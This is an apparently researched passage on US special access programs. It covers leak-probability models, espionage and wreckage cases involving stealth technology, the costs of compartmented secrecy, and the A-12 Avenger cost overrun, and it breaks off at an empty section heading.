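Grimes estimated p from three scandals. The National Security Agency's PRISM program, which collected internet users' data, stayed secret for about six years until Edward Snowden exposed it, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and he counted 6,700 people as knowing over 25 years. The third case was faulty forensic work at the FBI, which he counted 500 people as knowing about over six years. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p, getting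 about 4.1, 4.2 and 245 in a million, respectively. He used the lowest so as not to understate how well conspirators keep secrets.

The choice makes an enormous difference to the chance of exposure within ten years:

| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 32% | more than 99% |

Readers criticized the mathematics within days, as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) records, and Grimes published a *Correction* in March 2016. The original formula is right only when the number of people who know the secret stays the same, so the figures above stand. As those people died, the formula could show a fall in the chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. The corrected version adds up the yearly rate over time, so the total can only rise.

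The correction matters for a special access program because turnover steadily adds to the number of people who know the secret. If a program has 1,000 people at a time and replaces 200 of them a year, an average of 2,000 people will know the secret over the first ten years, ignoring deaths. The chance of exposure in that time is nearly 8 percent instead of 4 percent.

The formula has another problem even when the number of people who know the secret is constant. Its yearly rate can never exceed 1, so it never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. But if a million people know and p is 4 in a million, the definition of p implies a 98 percent chance that at least one of them exposes the secret in a year. The error is negligible for a program of a few thousand people.

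### Why the formula can mislead

Three cases are a very small sample and may not be typical. Grimes accepted that using only exposed secrets might make p too high, but thought his other cautious choices more than made up for it. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the independent scholar Kurtis Hagen replied that nobody can know whether they did, because there is no way to count the secrets that never came out.

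Hagen also objected to the inputs. Grimes counted whole institutions, although only some of the staff could have known the secret, which lowers p. He counted the Tuskegee study from 1947, when doctors were withholding an effective cure, rather than from 1932, when the deception began. If the secret lasted 40 years instead of 25, p for that case falls to about 2.6 in a million, and the chance that a secret shared by 10,000 people gets out within ten years falls from 32 percent to 23 percent. Tuskegee was also an unusual kind of secret, because the doctors published their results in medical journals throughout the study.

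The formula counts any leak as the end of the secret, but people often ignore leaks. Hagen notes that other insiders had revealed parts of the National Security Agency's surveillance before Snowden, but this had little effect because they lacked his documents. Most people in a compartmented program know only a fraction of the secret, so a single leak is even less likely to expose all of it.

The calculation also leaves out outsiders. Nearly 8,000 people worked on the A-12 spy plane and its variants at the peak. If all of them had known the secret for the four years between the contract and the announcement, the formula would give a 12 percent chance of exposure. One case can't refute that probability, but the formula doesn't account for the many people outside the program who saw or heard the plane, which made the secret hard to keep.

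For weapons, the biggest omission is theft by a rival. An appendix to the handbook, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, estimates that about one cleared American in 100,000 has deliberately passed secrets to a foreign government. The estimate is based on spies whose cases became public, and its author warns that it could be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also a total rather than a yearly rate, so it can't simply replace p in Grimes's formula. If the estimate is right, a program of 10,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of containing a spy.

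The handbook adds that careless talk may grow faster than the number of people on a project. Conversations between colleagues increase roughly with the square of the project's size, so doubling the staff could quadruple the chances of someone overhearing them. It says such conversations outside secure rooms are probably a major source of leaks.

A rival who steals a secret has good reason to keep quiet about it. The American public learned of the atomic bomb in August 1945, when the government chose to announce it, and by then Soviet intelligence had the design.

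## How stealth technology reached other countries

Rivals seldom announce what they have stolen, so the public mostly knows about losses of stealth technology that ended in a trial or a crash. Several engineers have been tried for selling documents or skills, and several stealth aircraft have come down where rivals could examine them.

Rivals could also learn about stealth without stealing anything. The theory behind the F-117 came from Ufimtsev's published work, and Soviet specialists followed the Western press closely. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* quotes a 1988 CIA memo, which concluded that the Soviets probably understood American stealth programs well and had begun one of their own. Bill Sweetman, who had written about the F-117's likely bases, accounted for 40 percent of the Western press references in Soviet writing on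 stealth. Still, the Russian company Sukhoi did not unveil a stealth fighter prototype until 2009. The Soviet collapse explains much of the delay, but building a stealth aircraft is also much harder than understanding how one works.

### William Bell and the quiet radar

A stealth aircraft that switches on an ordinary radar reveals itself, because an enemy can detect the signal. In the late 1970s Hughes Aircraft, a defense company in Los Angeles, was working on a "quiet radar", whose signal is hard to recognize as radar. William Bell, who managed a Hughes project to put it on tanks, sold classified papers to Marian Zacharski between 1978 and 1981. Zacharski was a machinery salesman and Polish intelligence officer who lived in the same apartment complex as Bell.

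The Department of Defense Industrial Security Review Committee's *Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Department of Defense Industrial Security Program* (1984) describes the case, drawing mainly on Zacharski's trial. Bell had a Secret clearance and had worked in defense for 25 years. Debts had driven him to bankruptcy in 1976. Zacharski played tennis with him for most of a year before asking for anything. He then paid Bell about $5,000 for a few introductions to people in the industry, and asked for company newsletters. In late 1978 Bell lent Zacharski a Secret proposal that Bell had written and was proud of. A year later Bell was photographing documents at home and carrying the film to Polish officers in Austria and, on the last of his four trips, in Geneva.

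Hughes searched employees at random as they left but never caught Bell. A Polish official assigned to the United Nations defected and told the FBI about Polish intelligence work in the United States. Bell's foreign travel had also raised suspicion, and he confessed in June 1981. A court sentenced Zacharski to life in prison and Bell to eight years, according to the Washington Post's *Polish Spy Sentenced to Life Term in Prison* (1981). Zacharski went home in 1985, when the United States traded four Eastern Bloc spies for 25 prisoners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed in East Bloc* (1985).

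Official accounts disagree about what Bell sold. According to the Pentagon committee, he apparently did not look beyond his own projects, and the trial confirmed the loss of the quiet radar and the tank weapon that used it. The CIA gave a much longer list in a 1982 report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It counted more than 20 highly classified reports, on systems including the quiet radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, the F-15's radar for attacking low-flying aircraft, the Phoenix and Patriot missiles, and a submarine sonar. The committee's account relied on evidence given in court, where prosecutors did not need to prove every loss.

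If the CIA's list is right, a man with a Secret clearance obtained papers on many weapons he wasn't working on, which access lists are meant to prevent. Neither account suggests that he had access to a stealth compartment or sold anything about the bomber's shape or coatings. Compartments may therefore have limited what leaked about the bomber to its radar.

The CIA expected the papers to save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars and to help them develop countermeasures, but it did not link any particular Soviet weapon to Bell. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, said the Soviets had benefited from American technology in the type of radar the F-15 used. However, they had many sources besides Bell. His papers probably saved them at most two or three years on radar design, and there is no reason to think they brought a Soviet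 stealth aircraft any closer.

### Thomas Cavanagh's offer

*Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (Newsweek, July 1981) reported that the Soviets had made the stealth bomber their next major espionage target. Three years later Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop's plant in Pico Rivera, California, tried to sell them the bomber's secrets, but they didn't respond.

The FBI caught an engineer named Cavanagh trying to sell stealth secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Gets Life Term in Bid to Sell 'Stealth' Secrets* (1985), wiretaps recorded him repeatedly trying to contact the Soviets. Two Russian-speaking agents posed as Soviet spies and met him three times in December 1984. The FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004) reports that he smuggled manuals and blueprints out of the plant under his coat. At the third meeting he took $25,000 and the agents arrested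 him. He pleaded guilty, and in May 1985 a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

Northrop's controls slowed him down but did not expose him. Melito (2007) writes in *May 23, 1985*, a post on an engineering blog, that the company audited his document safe on the day he first met the agents, and that only designated operators could run its copiers. He therefore could not hand over originals or make copies at work, so the agents brought a camera and copier. Random searches at the gate missed him, as they had missed Bell. Two days after the arrest, ABC World News Tonight (1984) reported that the FBI was reviewing security at the plant and that serious violations appeared to have occurred.

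The compartment would have restricted Cavanagh to the parts of the bomber he had been approved for, though the public accounts don't say which parts. He was caught through surveillance of foreign missions, which is separate from the compartment system. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in findings reprinted in *Decade of the Spy*, cited his case as evidence that this surveillance was vital.

Cavanagh did get one item to the Soviets. The prosecutor said it was a booklet Cavanagh had sent to attract their attention, and that it contained information about stealth they could not have obtained otherwise. But the prosecutor was asking for a 99-year sentence and had reason to stress the damage. A booklet meant as a sample could hardly have saved Soviet engineers more than a few months.

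### Noshir Gowadia and the Chinese missile

Noshir Gowadia worked at Northrop from 1968 to 1986 and helped design the B-2's propulsion system. He lost his clearance in 1997. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*, he traveled to China six times between July 2003 and June 2005 to help engineers there design an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. The nozzle was meant to give off less heat, making the cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to lock on to.

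Gowadia sold his labor as well as information. He designed the nozzle, supported the tests, analyzed the results and predicted how the missile would appear to an American air-to-air missile. China had paid him at least $110,000 when the FBI arrested him in October 2005.

His lawyers argued that he had given China only unclassified information, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). The Air Force's investigative service, AFOSI, reported that a jury convicted him on 14 counts in August 2010 but acquitted him of three other charges of passing classified information. The convictions covered two transfers to China, one of a presentation about the nozzle and the other of a computer file of predictions.

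The jury also found that he had illegally disclosed the range at which infrared missiles could lock on to the B-2. China may not have received this information. According to the Deseret News' *Engineer gets 32 years for military secrets sale*, the Justice Department said only that the recipients were not authorized to have it. The article also reports that jurors found he had tried to sell classified stealth technology to the Swiss government and to companies in Israel and Germany.

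By his first trip, Gowadia had been out of Northrop for 17 years and without a clearance for six, so access lists and document logs could no longer stop him. Compartments may have kept him from learning much about the B-2's radar-evading shape and coatings, but he may have sold exhaust designs simply because they were his specialty. He drew suspicion by marketing his consulting firm aggressively, according to AFOSI's *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*. An FBI agent said analysts made the prosecution possible by working through his bank and tax records.

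Federal prosecutors said the full damage might never be known, and there is no public proof that China put Gowadia's nozzle on a missile in service. Still, an experienced designer can steer a team away from approaches he knows will fail. It seems plausible that Gowadia's help saved China two or three years on this one component, which would make it more valuable to a rival than many stolen drawings.

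### What a captured aircraft leaves out

Engineers who recover an aircraft can measure its shape and analyze its materials. They can't see the order in which workers applied the layers of a coating, the temperatures used, or the error allowed at each joint. The aircraft also doesn't contain the designers' failed attempts or the software that predicted its radar cross section. Flight-control software may be aboard, but a crash can destroy it and encryption can make it unreadable.

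Soviet experience shows how much manufacturing matters. After the Second World War the Soviets copied an entire American bomber as the Tu-4. By the 1970s, according to the CIA's 1982 report, their aircraft designers needed American manufacturing methods even more than data about American advances. The report gives the example of the tiny bearings that missile guidance depends on. Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings with their own machines, but would have had to throw away an abnormally high share. They solved the problem by buying American grinding machines, which they could not have got by capturing a missile.

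Hackers can steal some of the information that wreckage doesn't provide. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack American contractors for data on military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters.

### The F-117 lost over Serbia

On March 27, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile crew under Zoltán Dani shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft west of Belgrade with an S-125, a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. The crew first detected the aircraft with a radar whose waves were about two meters long. The F-117's flat panels were less effective against these than against the short waves that guide missiles. The long-wave radar was too imprecise to aim a missile, so the crew waited until the aircraft was about eight miles away and then switched on their targeting radar for a few seconds. F-117s had also been flying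 predictable routes.

Much of the aircraft landed in a field, where television crews filmed villagers standing on it. Belgrade's aviation museum displays some of the pieces, and others reportedly went to Russia. The claim about China came mainly from Davor Domazet-Lošo, who was Croatia's military chief of staff when the aircraft came down. In January 2011, soon after China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew, he told the Associated Press that intelligence reports had described Chinese agents buying parts from local farmers. Chinese state media published a denial.

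His account is plausible, since China had good reason to want the pieces, but nobody has published the reports he described. Even if Chinese engineers had the wreckage, that would not show that they used it in the J-20, which has smooth, blended surfaces instead of the F-117's flat panels. The coatings would have been more useful than the shape and might have saved China a year or so of materials testing, but hardly the years of work needed to design and produce a new fighter. Other air defense crews could learn more from Dani's tactics, which they could study without the wreckage.

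### The helicopter in Pakistan

On May 2, 2011, an American helicopter crashed during the raid in Abbottabad, Pakistan, that killed Osama bin Laden. The raiders blew it up, but the tail section survived. News photographs showed a covered rotor hub and smooth edges unlike those of any known Black Hawk, the Army's standard transport helicopter. Within a day, the world knew from the pictures that the United States had a stealth helicopter.

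Pakistan returned the wreckage about three weeks later. That August the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Pakistan had let Chinese engineers photograph the tail and take samples of its skin. Pakistan and China denied it. If the report is right, the engineers had access to one section of the airframe, without the main rotor, engines or electronics, and this probably saved them months of work rather than years.

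Compartments had kept the helicopter secret from the public until that night, but an access list can't protect an aircraft that crashes in another country. The only sure protection is not to send it, which is why Weinberger had kept the F-117 out of the attack on Libya in 1986. Governments also work hard to recover wrecks. When an F-35 fell off an aircraft carrier into the South China Sea in January 2022, the U.S. Navy raised it from more than 12,000 feet down.

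### Iran's copies of the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth drone whose existence the US government had acknowledged two years earlier. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, and an Iranian engineer told a reporter that his colleagues had fed it false satellite navigation signals. American officials blamed the loss on a malfunction. Neither side has published conclusive evidence. President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

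Iran had captured a complete RQ-170 airframe, which is far more useful than scattered pieces. In 2014 it showed what it called a working copy, and it later unveiled smaller drones with the same tailless, wing-shaped body. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. The Israeli military said the drone was modeled on the RQ-170.

The incident showed that Iran could build a flying copy and send it on a real mission. The copy may not have been stealthy, since Israeli forces said they had tracked it from launch and let it cross the border before destroying it. Israel may have been watching that base closely, so one interception can't establish how visible the drone was to radar. But Iran would have needed American coatings and very precise construction to match the original, and probably had neither.

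The capture may have saved Iran three to five years in developing a drone of this shape, which is difficult to keep stable without a tail. It probably saved much less time on stealth itself. Russia may also benefit, since American officials said in July 2022 that Iran had shown one of these drones to a visiting Russian delegation.

### Russia's loss in Ukraine

Russia lost a stealth drone of its own in October 2024. An S-70, a large drone built by Sukhoi, apparently went out of control over eastern Ukraine, and a Russian fighter shot it down. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, and Ukrainian military intelligence said it found electronics from American and European companies inside.

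Ukraine and its allies could now measure the drone's structure and test its materials, though the fire had destroyed much of it. American companies had been building stealth aircraft for more than 40 years, so the wreck was unlikely to save them development time. It would be more useful for learning how well Russian radar-absorbing materials perform and which foreign parts Russia still depends on.

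## What compartmented secrecy costs in money, time and shared knowledge

Compartments may have limited what William Bell and Noshir Gowadia could sell. The government pays for this protection, including guards, safes and alarms, whether or not anyone tries to steal a secret. Compartments also lead people to repeat work, delay it or never do it, and those losses are harder to count.

### What security adds to a program's budget

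The Joint Security Commission gathered the best-known estimates in 1994. *Understanding Security Costs*, a chapter of its report, compares direct security spending with total operating costs. The last column below applies the chapter's percentages to a program that spends $1 billion a year.

| Kind of program | Direct security cost | On $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5 to 1% | $5 million to $10 million |
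| Acknowledged, or ordinary classified | 1 to 3% | $10 million to $30 million |
| Unacknowledged | 3 to 10% | $30 million to $100 million |

At the midpoint of each range, hiding a program's existence adds about 4.5 percentage points, or $45 million a year on this budget. The commission did not publish how many programs these ranges were based on, and called them only "some verifiable data points".

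One SAP manager told the commission that security could take as much as 40 percent of operating costs. That might be true of a small program, because guarding a building costs about the same however little work is done there. If guards and alarms cost $4 million a year, they take 40 percent of a $10 million annual budget but 0.4 percent of a $1 billion one.

Wages for guards, document clerks and security managers made up 60 to 80 percent of what contractors billed for security. Buildings, locks and alarms accounted for another 10 to 30 percent. The bills mostly left out the time other staff spent filling in questionnaires and escorting visitors.

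The commission thought these hidden costs were probably much larger, and gave two examples. A West Coast company had to send staff regularly to a sensitive site near Boston, and the program's manager made them change planes on each trip to hide the link between the company and the site. Another contractor wanted to move 170 employees to work for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them had clearances on record in a shared database, but the agency demanded new personal histories and judged every case again. It had processed 32 people after six months, and at that rate the whole group would have taken more than two and a half years.

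### Why official totals disagree

In 1997, the Moynihan Commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, put the cost of protecting classified information in fiscal year 1995 at more than $5.6 billion. Government agencies reported spending about $2.7 billion, and industry spent an estimated $2.9 billion. The government figure left out the CIA, counterintelligence, and the protection of sensitive unclassified information.

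Later totals came from the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system for the president.

| Fiscal year | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2010 | $10.17 billion | |
| 2011 | $11.36 billion | |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | |

The 2005 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, the 2010 figure from the National Coalition for History, the 2011 figure from *"Top Secret America" Price Tag at Record High* (Khan, 2012), and the 2017 figure from *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (Price, 2018). None of these totals shows SAPs separately.

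The government's reported spending rose almost sevenfold in 22 years, while consumer prices rose by about 60 percent. Some of that growth is real, but agencies also changed what they reported. According to the Federation of American Scientists, other intelligence agencies followed the CIA in classifying their costs from 2006, so the 2010 and 2011 totals leave out much of the spending on the most secret work.

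The industry numbers are even less reliable. Contractors' estimated costs fell by about half between 1995 and 2005, while the government's nearly tripled. The 2005 estimate for industry was almost double the one for 2004. Contractors' spending is unlikely to have swung so much, and changes in method probably explain most of the difference. A second commission, JSC II, later found that officials calculated industry's costs by a different method from the government's, so adding the two together is questionable.

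In 1989 the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, had put industry's security costs at $13.8 billion, nearly five times the 1995 estimate. It extrapolated from 14 large companies, while the 1995 estimate used a sample of 23. The choice of companies matters because 10 to 20 percent of contractors accounted for 60 to 80 percent of security costs. If 15 companies out of 100 account for 70 percent of the cost, assuming that the other 85 spend as much on average would give a total 4.7 times the true one. The association may not have made this mistake, but it is easy to make when extrapolating from large companies.

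One government organization estimated that a system for tracking its contractors' security costs would cost $12 million to set up and $8 million a year to run. San Miguel (1993), in *Industrial Security Costs*, studied eight organizations to find out whether anyone could collect this information. Congress cut the national intelligence budget by 0.5 percent in fiscal year 1993 because the agencies could not justify their security spending.

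The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) again analyzes what agencies spend, but the figures are still unsettled, and ClearanceJobs described the recent ones as volatile.

### Why compartments multiply

An office that creates a compartment gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the burden. Its manager gains control over who sees the work and who can criticize it. The contractor bills the government for the security, often as overhead, and other offices have to work without knowing what the program has learned.

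Officials also have personal reasons to choose more secrecy. In *Over-classification*, a critical account from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Sokolski (2023) argues that officials risk their careers by revealing too much but rarely suffer for hiding too much. The Pentagon had more than 2,000 classification guides when he wrote, and some contradicted each other, so the safest choice was usually the most restrictive one.

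GAO reported in May 1988 that the Defense Department had no clear definition of a special access program, kept no central list of them and could not say how many existed. Officials justified special access by citing a program's sensitivity, without showing that normal security would fail to protect it.

Later counts are approximate:

| Date | Defense Department SAPs | SCI compartments |
|---|---|---|
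| Late 1980s | About 200 | About 800 |
| 1994 | More than 100 | More than 300 |
| 1997 | About 150 | About 300 |

The apparent rise in SAPs after 1994 may not be real, since "more than 100" could mean nearly 150. According to *Rethinking Classification*, the counts leave out subcompartments and SAPs that officials had created but not formally approved. The fall since the 1980s probably reflects real closures, although officials can also lower the count by making several programs subcompartments of one.

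Large compartments need more guards, because staff have to protect everything inside them. One general told the Joint Security Commission that it was like guarding every blade of grass on a baseball field, and that he needed a hundred players when four could have protected home plate.

### Why security rules did not transfer

Each program manager could write separate rules for a contractor working on several SAPs. In 1995 the government offered managers a "menu of options" for contractor security, which left room for conflicting choices. A security officer from a large company showed the Moynihan Commission a thick set of forms written by different program managers, many of which collected the same information.

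Each manager was responsible for his own program's secrets and had little reason to trust another manager's checks. If he accepted someone whom another program had vetted and that person turned out to be a spy, he would share the blame, while the contractor would benefit most from the time saved.

Managers could not easily have solved this among themselves. If 150 of them had to agree in pairs to accept each other's checks, they would have needed 11,175 agreements. A common standard needs only one decision, but somebody above the managers has to make and enforce it. The department's 2025 security manual partly provides such a standard, and some SAPs must now accept earlier checks.

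### The reforms of 2023 and 2024

Military space officials were among the most outspoken critics of compartments. According to Sokolski, the heads of Space Command and the Space Force complained that excessive secrecy hindered work with allies, protected duplicate programs and kept out small companies. Limits on how many people could have access also delayed the hiring of skilled staff.

At the end of 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a new classification policy for space programs. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, announced it in January 2024 and said it replaced a document about 20 years old. The policy is classified. Plumb said moving a program from special access down to Top Secret would make it much more useful to the armed forces, and he hoped the change would eventually let them share more with allies.

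The rules that Hicks approved in September 2024 extended the effort to all the department's special access programs. Grouping similar secrets under umbrellas should make duplicate work easier to find, and telling military planners about new weapons earlier should help them prepare to use them.

Little public evidence shows what the changes have achieved. The department has not published the number of programs before and after them, and that number would be a poor measure of access anyway. Better measures would be how many planners gain access before a weapon enters service and how long a person cleared for one program waits to join another.

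An earlier reform at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, gives some reason for optimism. Soldiers in Afghanistan could not share the agency's classified images with allied troops, so American units bought commercial ones instead. The agency's leaders ordered staff to merge 65 classification guides into one, which took five months. The agency also promised to answer appeals against classification decisions within 30 days. But it had a commercial competitor, which a weapons program usually lacks.

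### What commanders and engineers did not know

Compartments can lead the government to pay for the same invention more than once. If a program is unacknowledged, engineers elsewhere may not know that another agency is already solving their problem. The Joint Security Commission found that even when researchers outside a compartment caught up with the work inside it, some managers would not accept this as a reason to open the program. The commission judged that the chance to use outside research was probably worth much more than the cost of the guards, but it gave no figure for such losses.

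Secrecy also kept weapons from the people who would use them. In *Classification Management* the commission reported that there was no effective way to tell combatant commanders about every system they might use. Some commanders learned of a weapon under restrictions so tight that they could not put it in a war plan. A senior officer on the Joint Staff said that the military treated some capabilities as "pearls too precious to wear". During the Gulf War one officer regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe to get intelligence released from compartments and bring back as much paper as they could carry.

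The physicist Richard Feynman described an alarming example from the Manhattan Project in a 1975 lecture. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs, but most of them did not know what it was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, saw workers handling large quantities of uranium dissolved in water.

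The managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and thought they were safe because they never kept that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split them much more readily. A far smaller amount dissolved in water could therefore start a chain reaction. The burst of radiation could have killed people nearby, though the uranium would not have exploded like a bomb.

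Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. The Army had preferred that the workers there not know how neutrons behaved, since that was part of the bomb's secret. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Feynman to say that the laboratory could not accept responsibility for Oak Ridge's safety unless its workers were fully informed. The officer in charge thought for about five minutes and agreed, and engineers then redesigned the plant.

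Feynman was a gifted storyteller speaking thirty years later, so he may have embellished the details. His account still shows a weakness in the need-to-know rule, which is that someone has to understand both the secret and another person's job to see that the person needs it. The managers at Oak Ridge did not know there was a question to ask, and few of the people who could have answered it had seen the plant.

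Managers can also lose the lessons of past programs and repeat mistakes that earlier teams took years to correct. Sokolski reports that the Pentagon lacks historians and records staff with the right access, so even its classified histories of SAPs have gaps.

### What happened when the government hid patents

Most evidence about lost knowledge is anecdotal. The economist Daniel Gross measured part of the cost in a 2019 working paper on patents during the Second World War. The U.S. Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. Most orders covered advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them together at the end of the war.

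This gave Gross something like an experiment, because the orders affected some companies and technical fields much more than others. He found that companies that had received orders in a field later moved their patenting to other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the secrecy ended. The orders also made it harder for companies to sell products based on the inventions, and reduced later inventions that built on them. But they kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

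The government did not choose the fields at random. Demand for radar would have fallen after the war anyway, and companies could have left the field for that reason. Patents are also an incomplete measure of invention, since a company that expects secrecy orders may keep inventing but stop applying for patents.

The study applies only partly to weapons programs. The orders covered inventions that companies might have sold to the public, while a SAP usually protects work that the government has paid for and may be the only customer for. Secrecy should do less commercial harm where there is no civilian market. The effect on later inventors probably applies more fully, since engineers cannot build on ideas they have never seen, whoever paid for them.

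### Are secret programs faster?

Supporters of special access can point to some fast schedules. The U-2 first flew about eight months after its first contract, and the F-117 after 31 months. The Moynihan Commission, which was generally critical of secrecy, praised the Skunk Works for protecting a rapid effort to build a spy plane.

Secrecy could speed up a program by keeping out people who might demand changes, and members of Congress are less likely to fight over a contract they have not heard of. It can also slow a program down, because new engineers wait months for clearances and a team cannot easily ask an outside specialist for help.

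The famous programs also had advantages that did not require secrecy. The U-2, for example, had a small team, few reports to write and money already set aside. A public program could have all of this if officials and Congress agreed.

The YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, was developed almost as fast as the secret Have Blue demonstrators. The Air Force announced the YF-16 project publicly and gave General Dynamics a good deal of freedom in the design. The company won the contract in April 1972, and the aircraft made its official first flight in February 1974, about 22 months later. Lockheed received its order for Have Blue in April 1976 and flew the first aircraft after about 20 months. Have Blue was the more unusual aircraft, so Lockheed may deserve more credit for its schedule, but a two-month difference is too small to suggest that secrecy makes engineers much faster.

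The A-12 spy plane was much harder to build than the U-2, and it flew a year late even though its builders used the same methods and the same secrecy.

The public also sees a biased sample of secret programs, because officials have more reason to publicize successes than failures. If half of 100 secret programs were fast and half were slow, and officials declassified 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones, outsiders would see 50 programs, 80 percent of them fast, and could easily conclude that secrecy works.

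Auditors with the right access could test the claim properly by comparing secret and open programs with similar budgets, technical difficulty and numbers of reviewers. A 2015 law makes this easier because it lets the Pentagon skip much of its normal purchasing process for prototypes it expects to demonstrate within five years, whether or not they are secret. If the open programs that use the law finish as quickly as comparable SAPs, the shorter process probably explains the speed.

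Auditors could also study programs that lost their special access status partway through while keeping the same contractor, team and budget. If work slowed after the controls ended, that would be evidence that secrecy had helped. The defense committees probably already have much of the data in past annual reports on SAPs.

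## Overruns and failures that secrecy kept from overseers

Special access can keep out not only rivals but also the cost analysts, auditors and regulators who would normally notice problems. Many open programs overrun too, so an overrun in a secret program doesn't prove that secrecy caused it. To judge each failure, we need to know which check existed, who was outside the compartment, and whether officials would have caught the problem sooner in an ordinary program.

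The best-documented case is the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers.

### A fixed price for an unfamiliar aircraft

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to replace its A-6 attack aircraft by 1994. The replacement, the A-12, was a special access program from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it together. They agreed to build eight aircraft for flight tests and five for ground tests, and to make the first flight in June 1990.

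The contract set a target price of $4.379 billion, made up of $3.981 billion in costs and $398 million in profit. If costs rose above $3.981 billion, the government would pay 60 percent of the excess and the companies 40 percent, until the government's bill reached a ceiling of $4.777 billion. If costs ran $500 million over, for example, the government would pay $300 million of the excess and the companies' profit would fall to $198 million. The companies would pay for everything above the ceiling, so they would lose $1 billion if the work cost $1 billion more than that.

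A fixed price works best when the builder already knows how to make the product. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reported that neither company had enough experience with the composite materials the aircraft needed. They planned to go from design to assembly in nine months instead of the usual fourteen. They were also on rival teams competing to build an Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst said they were unwilling to share technology. By January 1991 the A-12 Avenger II was 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months late.

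The companies had a strong reason to be optimistic about costs, because the Navy paid them every month for up to 80 percent of their costs but had to reduce the payments once the expected total passed the ceiling. Officials did not apply this rule until September 1990, when payments fell by about a tenth. Auditors found that unrealistic estimates had already led the Navy to overpay the companies by $227 million. The Navy said it recovered the money from later payments.

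### Who knew, and when

In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs, including the A-12 Avenger II. Several people had already seen signs of trouble.

| Date | Who | What they knew or said |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | The contract could go $200 million over its ceiling |
| Fall 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | It would go $500 million over and run at least a year late |
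| March 27, 1990 | Gary Christle, a senior Pentagon cost analyst | It would go at least $1 billion over |
| April 5, 1990 | Cheney | Heard the $1 billion estimate at a briefing, with little discussion |
| April 13, 1990 | The companies' executives | General Dynamics admitted a risk of $100 million to $300 million over; McDonnell Douglas expected no overrun |
| April 26, 1990 | Cheney, to Congress | The work would stay within the ceiling, and the aircraft would fly by early 1991 |
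| May 4, 1990 | The companies, to the Navy's program manager | They would very likely go over the ceiling |
| May 31, 1990 | The Navy | Ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion |
| June 1, 1990 | The companies, to the Navy | They would be late, miss some specifications and overrun by more than they could absorb |

The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, replaced his analyst's estimate with a lower one in reports to his superiors. The comptroller's warning went no further after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, disagreed with it. In May, Rear Admiral John Calvert refused to take the companies' admission to the Navy's top acquisition official until he had a fix to propose. He reportedly said that otherwise the official "may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld then kept quiet at a meeting about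 whether to order the production aircraft.

In 1987 Congress had demanded regular cost reports on this aircraft, but they presumably did little good because the information came from the same officials who were telling Cheney that everything was under control.

The Navy then held an inquiry under one of its lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, whose team reported in November 1990 that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if officials had used them properly. The Navy punished three officers, one of whom had to retire. Betti resigned after the inspector general criticized him for accepting the companies' assurances without making anyone show where Christle's analysis was wrong. The inspector general also wrote that Christle had found the program at least a year behind schedule, but the Pentagon's research director replied that the analysis had not assessed the schedule.

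### How much secrecy mattered

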